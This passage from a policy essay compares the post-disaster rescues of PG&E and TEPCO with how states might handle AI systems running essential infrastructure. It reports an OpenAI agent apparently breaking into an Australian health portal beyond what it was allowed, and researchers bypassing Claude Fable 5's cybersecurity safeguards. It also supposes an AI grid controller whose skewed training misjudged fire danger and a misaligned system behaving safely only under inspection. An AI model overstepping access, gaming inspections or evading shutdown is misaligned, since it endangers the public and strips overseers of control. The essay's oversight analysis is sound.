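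That September the legislature passed Senate Bill 254, which added about $18 billion in a separate account for fires that start after September 19, 2025. Utility shareholders pay half, and customers pay the rest through a charge they can't avoid by switching to another power supplier. The bill's text appeared only in the last days of the session, as with several of California's other utility laws.

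The utilities got this money without cutting any investment. They could plausibly argue that the first fund might run out, and a state study later suggested that even the second was too small. The state would need about $36 billion for a fund with a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years, according to Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026).

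PG&E, SDG&E and SCE (2025) wrote in their submission to that study that California needs "stable utilities to provide continuous service". This conflates the company with the service, which continued throughout PG&E's bankruptcy. Bankruptcy does delay payments to victims and make borrowing harder, and those were the better arguments for a larger fund.

### Newsom's plan and the narrower bill

In August 2026, with less than five months left in office, Governor Newsom tried to reduce what utilities pay after a fire, as Kuang and Sumagaysay reported in *Newsom makes last-minute push for California utilities to pay less for wildfires* (2026). The main proposal was to end subrogation, the right of insurers to sue a utility for what they have paid their policyholders. Insurers had used that right to recover $11 billion from PG&E's bankruptcy.

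Newsom argued that survivors who had lost their homes should come before insurers and the hedge funds that buy up insurers' claims. He also wanted to spare customers the higher interest that a risky utility pays. Survivors of the Eaton Fire called the plan a bailout, and more than 50 of them protested outside the governor's mansion. The Los Angeles Times reported that the utilities had created a group that claimed to speak for fire survivors and bought social media advertisements.

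Insurers used much the same pressure as the utilities. Insurance executives warned that premiums would rise if insurers had to absorb the cost of fires that utilities start. Lawmakers also worried that insurers might leave the state, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal*. Californians with mortgages need insurance almost as much as electricity, and insurers can leave the state, whereas PG&E can't move its network.

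On Saturday, August 29, Newsom gave up most of the plan and agreed with legislative leaders on a narrower bill, SB 492.

| Issue | Newsom's plan | SB 492 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' lawsuits against utilities | End them | Allow them, but limit some of the insurers' legal fees |
| Survivors' damages for pain and suffering | Limit them | No limit |
| Very large fire costs | Limit what the fund pays a utility to $6 billion and charge customers for the rest | No change |
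| Investors who buy fire claims | Keep them from profiting at survivors' expense | Ban private equity and hedge funds from the business |

SB 492 would also have created a faster way to pay survivors, with a decision on each claim within 60 days and an offer within 30 days after that. Executives would have lost their short-term bonuses after a fire that damaged 500 or more buildings.

The utilities and their investors disliked the compromise. On Monday, August 31, PG&E's shares fell more than 18 percent to about $13.50, and Edison's fell 24 percent, according to T&D World. Such a fall makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares. To raise $1 billion, PG&E would have needed to issue about 61 million shares at the earlier price and 74 million at the new one.

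T&D World also described SB 492 as if it were already law, but the bill never became law. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas declined to bring it to a vote on September 1, the last day of the session, as Sumagaysay reported in *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session* (2026). Rivas said the bill did not yet deliver enough relief, accountability or reform. Newsom had told reporters the night before, "I know we all hate utilities, so no one wants to defend a utility."

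The bill's failure denied the utilities their main request, but it also denied survivors faster payments and let executives keep their bonuses. PG&E's shares rose 7 percent afterward. Investors may have preferred no law to one that restricted the company without reducing its fire costs, or they may have hoped for a better bill later.

### The $2 billion investment cut

On September 2, the day after the bill died, PG&E cut its planned investment for 2027 from $13.4 billion to $11.4 billion. Its chief executive, Patti Poppe, said California law puts more wildfire risk on utilities than any other state's does, so lenders charge more. "We're unable to fund the continued transformation at our current pace," she said, according to KTVU's *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*. The company said it would keep its wildfire safety work intact but might take longer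 to connect new homes, data centres and clean energy projects. It later wrote to thousands of customers warning of delays.

Poppe had said for months that she would reconsider PG&E's investment plans if the law didn't change, so the move may not have been retaliation, despite its timing. Her position also had some support in the credit market. *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch lowered its outlook for PG&E on September 16, complaining that the legislature had found no lasting way to "socialize wildfire liabilities". PG&E still lacks the investment-grade rating it has wanted since it left bankruptcy.

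PG&E itself doesn't seem to have suffered much from the cut. PG&E (2026) reported a third-quarter profit of $749 million and kept its profit forecast for 2027. Shareholders would feel the effect later. At a 7.5 percent return, $2 billion of investment earns lenders and shareholders about $150 million a year, which PG&E gives up for as long as it delays. A company can wait a year or two on those terms, which makes the pressure believable, but continued cuts to investment would reduce its profits.

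State senator Sasha Renée Pérez, whose district includes the neighbourhood the Eaton Fire destroyed, wrote to the CPUC that lawmakers should not give in to "threats to withhold the investments needed to serve our communities". She pointed out that PG&E and Edison were still paying dividends while they complained of financial weakness.

Mark Toney, who runs the consumer group TURN, was upset that the legislature had done nothing, but PG&E's delay in investing didn't shock him. He compared it to waiting to buy a car until your credit improves, since customers pay the interest. He objected to PG&E's preference for burying lines, which by his figures costs about $4 million a mile, five times as much as insulated overhead lines. In the same quarter as the cut, PG&E filed a plan to bury 5,000 miles of line. At those rates, burial would cost $20 billion and insulation $4 billion. PG&E says burial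 removes 98 percent of the wildfire risk on a line, which insulation may not match. But since the company can't afford its current pace of investment, it should explain why it prefers the more expensive method.

### The cap that the utilities want

The utilities kept lobbying after September, this time for a special session of the legislature. Under current law, the cap on what an imprudent utility must repay the Wildfire Fund ends once both the original fund and the 2025 addition run out. The utilities want to make the cap permanent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026). PG&E's shareholders would then pay at most $5.1 billion for a fire caused by the company's imprudence, and its customers would pay the rest.

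Suppose PG&E imprudently starts a fire that causes $12 billion of damage after California's wildfire fund has run out. Under current law, shareholders would owe all of it. With a permanent cap, they would owe $5.1 billion and customers would owe $6.9 billion, or about $430 for each of the 16 million people PG&E serves.

The utilities answer that customers already pay for the open-ended risk through higher interest, every year, whether or not anything burns. If the cap lowered PG&E's interest rate by one percentage point on $40 billion of debt (both figures are only for illustration), customers would save $400 million a year. They would come out ahead if the yearly chance of a $12 billion fire like this one were below

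$0.4 billion ÷ $6.9 billion ≈ 5.8%

Nobody knows that chance very well, and the cap itself could raise it by giving shareholders less reason to prevent fires. The saving would also arrive slowly, as old loans came due. If lenders charged just enough to cover their expected losses from the risk, customers would gain nothing on average by taking it over. The case for a cap depends on lenders charging considerably more than that. They may, because they dislike rare and enormous losses, but the lower interest rate is only an estimate, and the law would require the transfer of the $6.9 billion either way.

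The CPUC agrees with the utilities about the problem, though not necessarily about this remedy. In a report that Newsom requested on the day SB 492 failed, it called the liability system "not sustainable", according to Taylor's *California regulator calls wildfire liability system 'not sustainable' after reform deal fails*.

### What PG&E lost in the legislature and gained at the CPUC

The utilities' plan failed despite Governor Newsom's support, so PG&E cannot get whatever it wants by delaying investment. According to Boston 25 News, Newsom rarely loses such fights in a legislature that his own party controls. He later said that he was "one or two votes short in the Senate" (KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026)). His count is hard to check because no vote took place.

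Newsom then signed several laws unfavorable to the utilities. One, SB 905, requires the CPUC to consider lowering the profit rate on some investments, including buried lines. Another requires it to penalize utilities that improperly charge customers for costs, according to California Political Review's *Newsom's signing saga is over* (2026). The utilities had fought SB 905 hard, and the bill's author said its success had been "not at all certain".

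PG&E has done better at the CPUC. On November 19 the commissioners approved two rate increases that let the company start billing customers for $2.2 billion, including $456 million in costs they had not yet reviewed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026). PG&E would have to refund anything the CPUC later rejects, and the company says overall rates will stay about the same because other charges are ending.

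A second proposal, still awaiting a vote in late November, would spare PG&E's shareholders most of the cost of damage from the Kincade and Dixie fires. It rejects consumer advocates' claims that the company was negligent. Judge Alsup had taken a much harsher view of the company's role in the Dixie Fire. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that the CPUC was "oriented toward protecting utilities from wildfire liabilities".

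None of this proves that PG&E's pressure worked on the commissioners. Regulators often finish pending cases before a new governor takes over, and some of the costs may be legitimate. But utilities probably have an advantage at the CPUC. The commissioners have to keep PG&E able to borrow, and a rate case runs to thousands of pages that few fire survivors have time to read. The question in Sacramento was easier for the public to understand, and the insurers had their own lobbyists there.

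The next attempt will probably fall to Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor on January 4, 2027. A special session before then is unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), and any unfinished bill from the old session has lapsed. Becerra has promised to freeze electricity rates, which would make it harder for PG&E to recover higher interest costs from customers.

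PG&E is also considering separating its gas business, which it didn't want the CPUC to force it to do in 2020. Poppe says the company might sell the business or spin it off so that gas customers no longer pay for wildfire risk, according to T&D World's *PG&E's Poppe Floats Gas Business Spin Scenario*. She would still prefer a change in the law. The idea is reasonable, but it weakens PG&E's case for refusing to sell its local wires to San Francisco, which has been trying to buy them since 2019. If separating the gas network can help customers, PG&E needs a better reason to keep a city's electric grid than the difficulty of separating it.

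### TEPCO's fifth special business plan

TEPCO can't bargain with the Japanese government in the same way, because the government can replace the company's directors. But the government is relying on TEPCO's profits to recover its money. When TEPCO asks to restart a reactor or raise its prices, it can say, usually truthfully, that the money will help pay for Fukushima.

When TEPCO issued its fifth special business plan in January 2026, it expected to lose 641 billion yen in the year to March. Reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which restarted in 2026, is worth about 100 billion yen a year to the company, so it would need more than six years to make up that loss.

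TEPCO has since shown possible investors a longer-term strategy that assumes four running reactors, according to 凤凰网's *东京电力拟投入超10万亿日元扩建AI电力基建，招揽全球科技巨头落地* (2026), a Chinese report based on Japanese media. Even four reactors would not earn enough to cover TEPCO's yearly Fukushima costs, and that number looks optimistic. Reactor 7 has passed its safety review, but the anti-terrorism facility it needs is behind schedule. TEPCO hasn't yet applied to restart reactors 3 to 5, and its two reactors at Higashidori are still only planned.

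TEPCO would also have to spend a lot before the strategy earned much. It wants to invest 10.2 trillion yen over nine years, including 4.9 trillion in the grid and 2.5 trillion in nuclear plants. The nuclear part averages about 280 billion yen a year, nearly as much as three running reactors bring in.

The government could reduce its financial interest in reactor restarts by writing off part of the money it expects to recover and letting taxpayers cover it openly. Ministers are reluctant to do that because the promise of repayment is what made the rescue acceptable.

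### The search for outside investors

TEPCO can't fund both this investment and Fukushima, so the January plan relies on outside capital. Five groups have joined the talks: SoftBank, Japan Industrial Partners, and the American investment firms KKR, Blackstone and Global Infrastructure Partners. SoftBank was the favourite by autumn, according to the FACTA headline *ソフトバンクが本命／東電にKKRら外部資本導入で崩れ去る「九電力体制」* (2026).

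On December 3 the newspaper Nikkei reported that TEPCO would keep its nuclear plants but group its other businesses under a new holding company and let outside investors own more than half of it. TEPCO said it had made no decision, according to CNA's *TEPCO plans outside majority stake in non-nuclear holding company, Nikkei says*. TEPCO hopes to raise more than 1 trillion yen, according to HeadTopics' *Tepco will Stromgeschäft von Fukushima-Lasten abspalten*, a summary of a German newspaper article.

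A trillion yen would cover two years of Fukushima costs. In return, TEPCO would permanently give up more than half the profit from its steadiest businesses. If it kept 49 percent, those businesses would have to slightly more than double their profit for TEPCO's share to match what it gets today, not counting any return on the sale money. New owners might manage that, because they could pay for grid upgrades that TEPCO can't afford. If they didn't, repaying the state would depend even more on the reactors.

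After the sale, the state would still hold a majority in the company that owes the compensation and owns the wrecked plant, but private investors would control the grid Tokyo depends on. Nikkei reported that this would be the first time outsiders had run the grid of a major Japanese utility. Those investors could then bargain as PG&E did, by slowing their spending until they got better terms, though a regulator would still set what they could charge for using the grid.

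TEPCO also plans to merge its units for dismantling the Fukushima plants with the one that handles compensation, perhaps as early as April 2027, according to company sources cited in Japan Today's *TEPCO to integrate Fukushima nuclear decommissioning, compensation units*. Together, the two changes would come close to the split between supply and clean-up that policymakers considered in 2013.

### What both companies expect from data centres

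Both companies tell the public that data centres will help lower other customers' bills. A large new customer can do this by paying part of the network's fixed costs. But if the company has to build new substations for that customer and charges it too little for them, other customers' bills go up.

PG&E says that every gigawatt of new data-centre demand could cut its customers' monthly electricity bills by 1 percent or more, "with appropriate pricing". It has connected 174 megawatts since 2024. At 1 percent per gigawatt, that would save customers about 0.17 percent, or 35 cents on a $200 bill. PG&E is offering lawmakers these savings while warning them that its investment cut could delay projects, including the data centres that the savings depend on.

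TEPCO wants to attract large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services by handling everything from the site and permits to the power supply, and to charge them a premium for this service. It plans to sell 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours to data centres in fiscal 2027, about eight times as much by fiscal 2035, and nearly sixteen times as much by fiscal 2040.

The fiscal 2035 target is about 34 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 3.9 gigawatts running day and night. One survey found that if companies build everything they have announced, Japan's AI data centres will have a total capacity of 4.9 gigawatts in 2033. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because TEPCO also supplies ordinary data centres and has two more years to reach its target. Even so, TEPCO seems to be counting on a very large share of a national boom that hasn't happened yet.

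Some of that boom may also bypass TEPCO's own sales business. Infobae's *Jera negocia con Anthropic y Meta para construir centros de datos* (2026) reports that JERA, a power generator that TEPCO owns jointly with Chubu Electric, is in talks with Anthropic and Meta about building data centres next to its plants around Tokyo. A data centre supplied directly by the plant next door may need much less power from the grid, and TEPCO would have to share JERA's profit with Chubu.

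## AI-run infrastructure: what carries over from the utilities

The survival of PG&E and TEPCO suggests that if an AI system caused a disaster while running a service people could not do without, the state would keep it running. This prediction could be about the service, the AI system, or the company that developed the system. The two rescues support it well for the service but less well for the company, since both states could probably have kept the power on under new owners. They offer only an analogy for the AI system, because no government has yet had to decide what to do with one that caused a disaster while running a power grid.

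Four conditions made it attractive to keep the utilities in business:

1. Customers could not go without the service for long.
2. Nobody could replace the company in time.
3. Victims' payments depended on the company's survival.
4. Only the company's people knew how to repair the damage.

Even the utilities met these conditions only partly. Californians put up with planned blackouts, PG&E could have had a new owner, and Japan could have paid Fukushima's victims directly and let another employer take on the engineers. An AI system might meet the conditions more fully than the utilities did, or hardly at all, depending on how people build and use it.

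### Asset, operator, manager and owner

A service needs equipment (the asset), someone to run it hour to hour (the operator), someone to decide what to spend and which risks to take (the manager), and someone to put up the money and take the profit (the owner). California and Japan treated these four roles differently.

| Role | At PG&E and TEPCO | What happened after the disasters | At a utility with an AI controller |
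|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Power lines and plants | The companies kept most of them | The same lines and plants, plus the AI system |
| Operator | Control-room staff and crews | Most stayed | The AI system, with some staff and crews |
| Manager | Directors and executives | Many lost their jobs | People, perhaps relying on the AI system's advice |
| Owner | Shareholders | They kept a diluted stake | Shareholders |

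Replacing managers makes sense if they caused the danger, though replacing PG&E's managers left its old power lines in place. An AI controller would be both asset and operator, because the utility buys or rents it as software and it makes decisions that control-room staff used to make. A state that followed the pattern in the table would dismiss the people in charge of the controller and keep the controller, even if it had caused the disaster.

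The table leaves out the developer, which trains the AI system and may supply it to many utilities. The developer is more like a company that builds reactors than like TEPCO. Japan's 1961 Act makes only a reactor's operator liable to victims, so suppliers owe them nothing. Under a similar rule for AI, a utility would have to pay for a fire caused by a controller it could not have inspected or repaired.

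### A grid run by an AI controller

Suppose a utility with 5 million customers gives an AI system control of its grid. The controller sets how much power plants produce, opens and closes switches, and decides when the wind makes a line too dangerous to leave on. It works well for six years, and the utility lets most of its human controllers go. Then it leaves a line on in a windstorm, and the line starts a fire that destroys a town. Investigators find that the controller had learned to underestimate fire danger because the utility judged it mainly on how few outages it caused.

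The state can replace the board the next morning, but the controller will make the same mistake in the next windstorm. The new directors can ask the developer to retrain it, which could take months, and they will want proof that the retraining worked. Whether they can switch the controller off in the meantime depends on how much of the grid people can run by hand.

Suppose the controller has a 2 percent chance each month of causing another fire with $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $200 million a month. Running the grid by hand costs an extra $50 million a month, and every percentage point of demand that staff can't serve costs customers another $50 million. If staff can serve *s* percent of demand, the state should switch the controller off when

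$50 million + (100 − *s*) × $50 million < $200 million

which is true when *s* is more than 97.

| Demand that staff can serve by hand | Monthly cost with the controller off | Expected monthly damage with it on | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | $200 million | Switch it off |
| 97% | $200 million | $200 million | Equal |
| 90% | $550 million | $200 million | Leave it on |
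| 60% | $2,050 million | $200 million | Leave it on |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how good a manual fallback has to be. If staff can serve 90 percent of demand by hand, the state is better off keeping a controller running that it expects to cause another such fire about once every four years.

The state could also limit the controller without shutting it off. For example, it could let the controller keep balancing supply and demand but return the decision about windstorms to people. This would remove most of the danger if the investigators had identified the fault correctly and the utility still had people who knew the lines.

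A regulated utility has a financial reason to let its manual fallback decline. It earns no return on the wages of standby controllers, but it earns one on the AI system if the regulator treats the system as an investment. PG&E had already lost some control of its tree inspections by leaving them to contractors.

Dependence on AI can therefore weaken human control even if nobody decides to give it up, because people stop practising and after some years nobody remembers how to do the work. A regulator could prevent this by making the utility run the grid by hand for a few days each year and measuring how much demand the staff can serve. The exercise would also have to assume that the controller's data centre had lost power, since a blackout could disable the system that is supposed to end it. A company can be unprepared for an emergency even without AI, as TEPCO was when it had not trained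 its staff for a total loss of power.

The calculation also works only if engineers can estimate the chance of another disaster. They can examine a worn hook and judge when it might break. Estimating the risk is harder if an AI system causes harm deliberately, meaning that it pursues a goal its operators don't want and takes their likely response into account. Such a system might behave safely during inspections and dangerously afterwards, so good test results would be weaker evidence that a retrained controller was safe. The state would then have more reason to leave it off.

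### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Users can replace today's AI models much faster than a power grid. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos 5, which only approved users could get, and Claude Fable 5, which is based on the same underlying system. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, describes Fable 5 as essentially a locked-down version of Mythos 5. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

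The order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocks requests resembling the reported technique and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the filter stops the technique in more than 99 percent of tests.

Fable 5's users still had Anthropic's other models during the nearly three weeks it was unavailable, whereas a city could hardly go that long without electricity. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), on the Estonian site am.ee, reported that new sessions switched to Opus 4.8 or to the user's default model. But existing sessions ended with an error, and Fable 5 stopped answering requests from other companies' software. A grid controller that relied on Fable 5 would have failed unless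 the utility had another model ready.

This was a weak test of dependence, because hardly anyone could have built an essential service on Fable 5 in the three days it had been out. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) reports Anthropic's protest that the government should not recall "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow weakness. That figure measures how many people could use the model, not how many needed it. The government was also acting on a possible danger, before any disaster had happened or there were victims to compensate.

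Competition made the suspension less disruptive but possibly less useful. Anthropic said that rival models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities and produce similar attack code. If so, an attacker could have used one of those instead. PG&E can prevent a dangerous line from starting a fire by switching it off, but a government may have to suspend several AI models to remove the danger.

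The Tech Portal reported that after July 1, Mythos 5 remained available only to selected American organizations working on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. These may be the users the government trusts most. They could also become the users who find the model hardest to give up, which would give them the best case for keeping it on after an accident.

The suspension raised a problem that had not arisen with either utility. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said it had also affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. California and Japan each made decisions about a company that supplied their own residents, but a British utility with an American AI controller could lose it because of an order from Washington, even if the controller had run the British grid perfectly.

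### Copies of the same controller

An AI controller is software, so a developer can quickly copy it to another utility. If a bad owner were the problem, a state could give another company a copy far more easily than San Francisco can buy PG&E's wires. But the copy would have the same faults as the original, so changing the owner would not help if the controller itself had caused the disaster.

Copying could also make a dangerous controller harder to switch off. If twenty utilities use the same one, a fault that starts a fire in one region is present in the other nineteen. The state would want to switch off all twenty copies at once, but then every utility would need its own manual operators and none could lend staff to a neighbour. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring utilities to buy from different developers, or requiring each to keep a rival system already tested on its own grid.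 Neither measure is certain to work, because separately developed systems may share a weakness.

A state can also stop a developer from training new models while leaving the existing ones in service. Customers would lose future improvements but keep the system they already use, just as the ban on running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa cut off nobody's power. A state could therefore discipline a developer this way even if the developer's existing controller were indispensable, although that controller would remain as dangerous as before.

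### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to punish Anthropic, whose AI models it was already using. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The designation threatened a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with defense companies.

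Two courts have since ruled differently on two separate designations. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation, which involved a different rule. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but the ruling doesn't stop the rest of the federal government from using it.

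Lin noticed a contradiction in how the government treated Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology. Lin thought this would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a threat to it. The government also kept talking with the company about sensitive uses of Mythos.

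The Pentagon could threaten to drop Anthropic because it could buy AI from someone else, whereas a household in northern California can't choose who runs its wires. Lin herself wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier. Switching still took time, as the Pentagon began removing Claude early in the year and hadn't finished by late September. The litigation may explain some of the delay.

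In the dispute, the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing two uses of its model and, in Lin's view, for criticizing the administration. Anthropic had not caused a disaster, so the dispute is not evidence that governments will discipline AI companies after one. A government that can easily change suppliers can demand either safer systems or fewer restrictions.

The judges also disagreed about how much control a developer keeps over a model after supplying it. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing certain tasks. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models already running in national security systems. Before buying a controller, a utility would need to settle whether the developer can change it remotely. A developer with that access could repair a fault quickly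 but could also introduce one, and the utility's managers would be only partly in charge.

### Australia and the OpenAI agent

On June 19, 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent's American developer, OpenAI, was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent had been researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

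OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, but the company did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed an address where members of the public report security problems. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

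Everyone in Paradise knew there had been a fire, and investigators only had to find its cause, whereas the Australian government didn't know that anything had happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The week before, OpenAI had said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using its own AI models. It had notified more than 100 organizations around the world.

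Of the four conditions, the need for the company's knowledge is the one AI developers most clearly meet today. OpenAI had the records of what its agents did and the computing power to search them. As with the engineers at Fukushima Daiichi, this is a reason to secure the knowledge but not to protect the company's owners. A state could require developers to keep such records and let independent investigators search them.

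Australia plans to do some of this. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* reports that the government announced mandatory safety and security standards for AI on November 10, 2026. A new regulator could fine companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One suggests considering a new crime for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Japanese prosecutors had no comparable charge to bring against TEPCO itself.

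OpenAI will probably escape punishment for the June break-in. The federal police said nobody had formally reported a crime and they had not started an investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law, but no court has ruled on that. Albanese didn't answer directly when reporters asked.

There is little evidence that the Australian government depends on OpenAI, though this could look like a government protecting a company it depends on. OpenAI's first two federal contracts in Australia were worth only A$50,000 and A$25,000, according to Startup Daily (2025). Each ran for a year, the first from June 2025 and the second from about October, so they don't show whether agencies kept buying from OpenAI after the breach became public.

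Australian agencies also use several suppliers. iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* surveyed 67 federal bodies and found about 29,000 paid licences for Microsoft's Copilot, 652 for a Google product at one department, and small trials of Claude. Microsoft has used OpenAI's models in Copilot, so the government may rely on OpenAI more than its direct contracts suggest. Australia's Department of Finance has described a trial that gives agencies access to AI models through one central connection. If the connection offers models from several developers, agencies could drop one supplier without rebuilding all their software, though a failure of the connection would affect everyone who used it.

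Two other explanations for Australia's restraint seem stronger. Albanese considered the direct effects of the breach minor, and his government wants AI companies to train models in Australia because it expects to gain more "access and influence" that way. AI companies can build their data centres in another country, whereas PG&E couldn't move its network out of California, so the AI companies' bargaining power is closer to that of a company deciding where to invest than to that of a utility whose customers can't leave.

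### Paying victims without saving the developer

A state can more easily let a company fail if the victims will be paid anyway. Several proposals for AI liability borrow from nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. It warns that a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) with access to critical infrastructure could cause widespread disruption before anyone could intervene.

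Critics of nuclear comparisons, including Kapoor, argue that nuclear weapons involve centralized control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, none of which applies to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that it compares AI with civilian power stations, not weapons. This answers only part of the objection, because a reactor accident also happens at a known place and has a clear beginning. The Medicare breach, by contrast, went unnoticed for weeks, and Australia learned of it only from OpenAI. *Catastrophic Liability* concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear one.

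American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy coverage and promised government help with larger losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers, who pool their risk, put considerable effort into pricing each reactor site by its danger. A careful operator could therefore pay a lower premium. But insurers limit their coverage, so they don't pay for the worst accidents and have less reason to study them.

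Adding public money raises the limit without removing it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers of funding under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. The total of €1.5 billion is about 2 percent of what TEPCO has paid in compensation.

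The paper also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The fire in the example above could count as one because the controller left the line on, or it could count as an ordinary power-line fire. If one insurer covers the controller and another covers the line, each has a reason to say the other should pay. Victims would be better off if a single insurer had to pay them first and then recover the other's share.

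*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) also treats nuclear power as a precedent for AI, and cites a proposal to make the government the insurer of last resort for AI risks that private insurers won't cover. Japan's experience suggests that such an insurer should pay victims directly and then claim the money from the developer, so that victims lose nothing if the developer goes bankrupt. The Japanese government gave the money to TEPCO instead, so it had to keep TEPCO solvent. The insurer should also avoid relying on the developer's shares the way California's Fire Victim Trust had to rely on PG&E's.

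Government insurance would create its own moral hazard unless the premiums reflected how dangerous each developer's systems were, and those premiums would be hard to set. Japan charged nuclear operators 0.03 percent of the insured sum each year to cover earthquakes and tsunamis. At that rate, the government would break even only if each plant needed a full payout no more than once in about 3,300 years. An insurer of AI controllers would have even less history to work from, and a new version of the system could make that history irrelevant.

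A government could still rescue an AI developer for purely financial reasons. One argument for rescuing TEPCO was that a default would have spread through the bond market. If banks and pension funds lent as heavily to an AI developer, a government might save it even though its customers could move to a rival the same day. Compensation insurance wouldn't prevent this, so financial regulators would have to limit how much any one bank or fund could lend to the company.
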